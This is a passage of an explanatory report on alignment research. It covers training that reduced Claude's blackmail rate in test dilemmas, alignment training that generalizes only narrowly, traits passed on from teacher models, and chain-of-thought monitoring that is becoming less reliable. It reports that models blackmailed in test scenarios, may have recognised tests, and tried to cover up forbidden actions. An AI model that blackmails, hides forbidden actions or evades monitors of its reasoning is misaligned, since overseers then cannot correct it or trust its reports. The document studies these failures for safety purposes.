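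The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma:

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
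| The same approach on a larger scale | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice came in ordinary chats in which the user had to decide what to do, so it resembled the tests far less than the other training did. But it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the similar dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour on audits outside the training. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave.

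This is good evidence that training can strengthen the link between a general moral judgment and action. To carry a lesson from advising a stranger about a copyright dispute to refraining from blackmail, a model probably has to represent something the two have in common, but that might be the character the model plays. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports their explanation. The training may therefore have taught the model more about staying in a well-behaved role than about blackmail.

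The model might also have learned to treat such dilemmas as likely tests. Its initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training could not have included them, but the model could still have detected signs that they were contrived. The researchers warn that zero blackmail on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

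### Why good behaviour often stays narrow

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and the obvious one, showing the model good behaviour in situations similar to the tests, carried over badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, in vision, training on altered pictures of animals improves counting on those pictures and little else.

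Part of the difficulty is that examples of good behaviour, like a set of labelled photographs, fit more than one rule. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on different documents about the values it should have, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values, which were determined by the earlier documents rather than the examples of behaviour. Both models evidently had several concepts available, so the result does not show that they lacked one.

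Training data can also transmit behaviour in ways people cannot see. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why a version of Gemini sometimes resorted to blackmail in a dilemma like Anthropic's. The model had learned from responses written by another model, its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the training data did not stop the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer them did. The researchers still do not know which details of the data are responsible.

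One explanation they consider is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs, even though they are unrelated to the trait. This is the closest parallel in language to the pictures that look mislabelled but teach a network to recognize cats. But subliminal learning requires the two models to have started from the same weights, so it is more like an adversarial bug, a quirk of one set of weights, than a pattern in ordinary text. It shows that evaluative behaviour can change because of patterns unrelated to what people mean by good and bad, but it doesn't show that a model's everyday moral judgments rest on such patterns.

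Other training does carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the training, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and the results are for the most successful of many attempts.

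A model might misbehave in a new setting because its concept of harm does not cover that setting, because nothing there prompts it to consider harm, or because it considers harm and carries on anyway. Poor generalization alone doesn't show which of these happened. Some recent incidents look like the third. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and a model can hardly hide an action because it was forbidden without representing that someone would object to it.

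Researchers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to tell these cases apart, as with the model that named blackmail before choosing it. This method is becoming less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers will increasingly have to look for the judgment in the model's internal activity, then change that activity to test whether the judgment affects what the model does.
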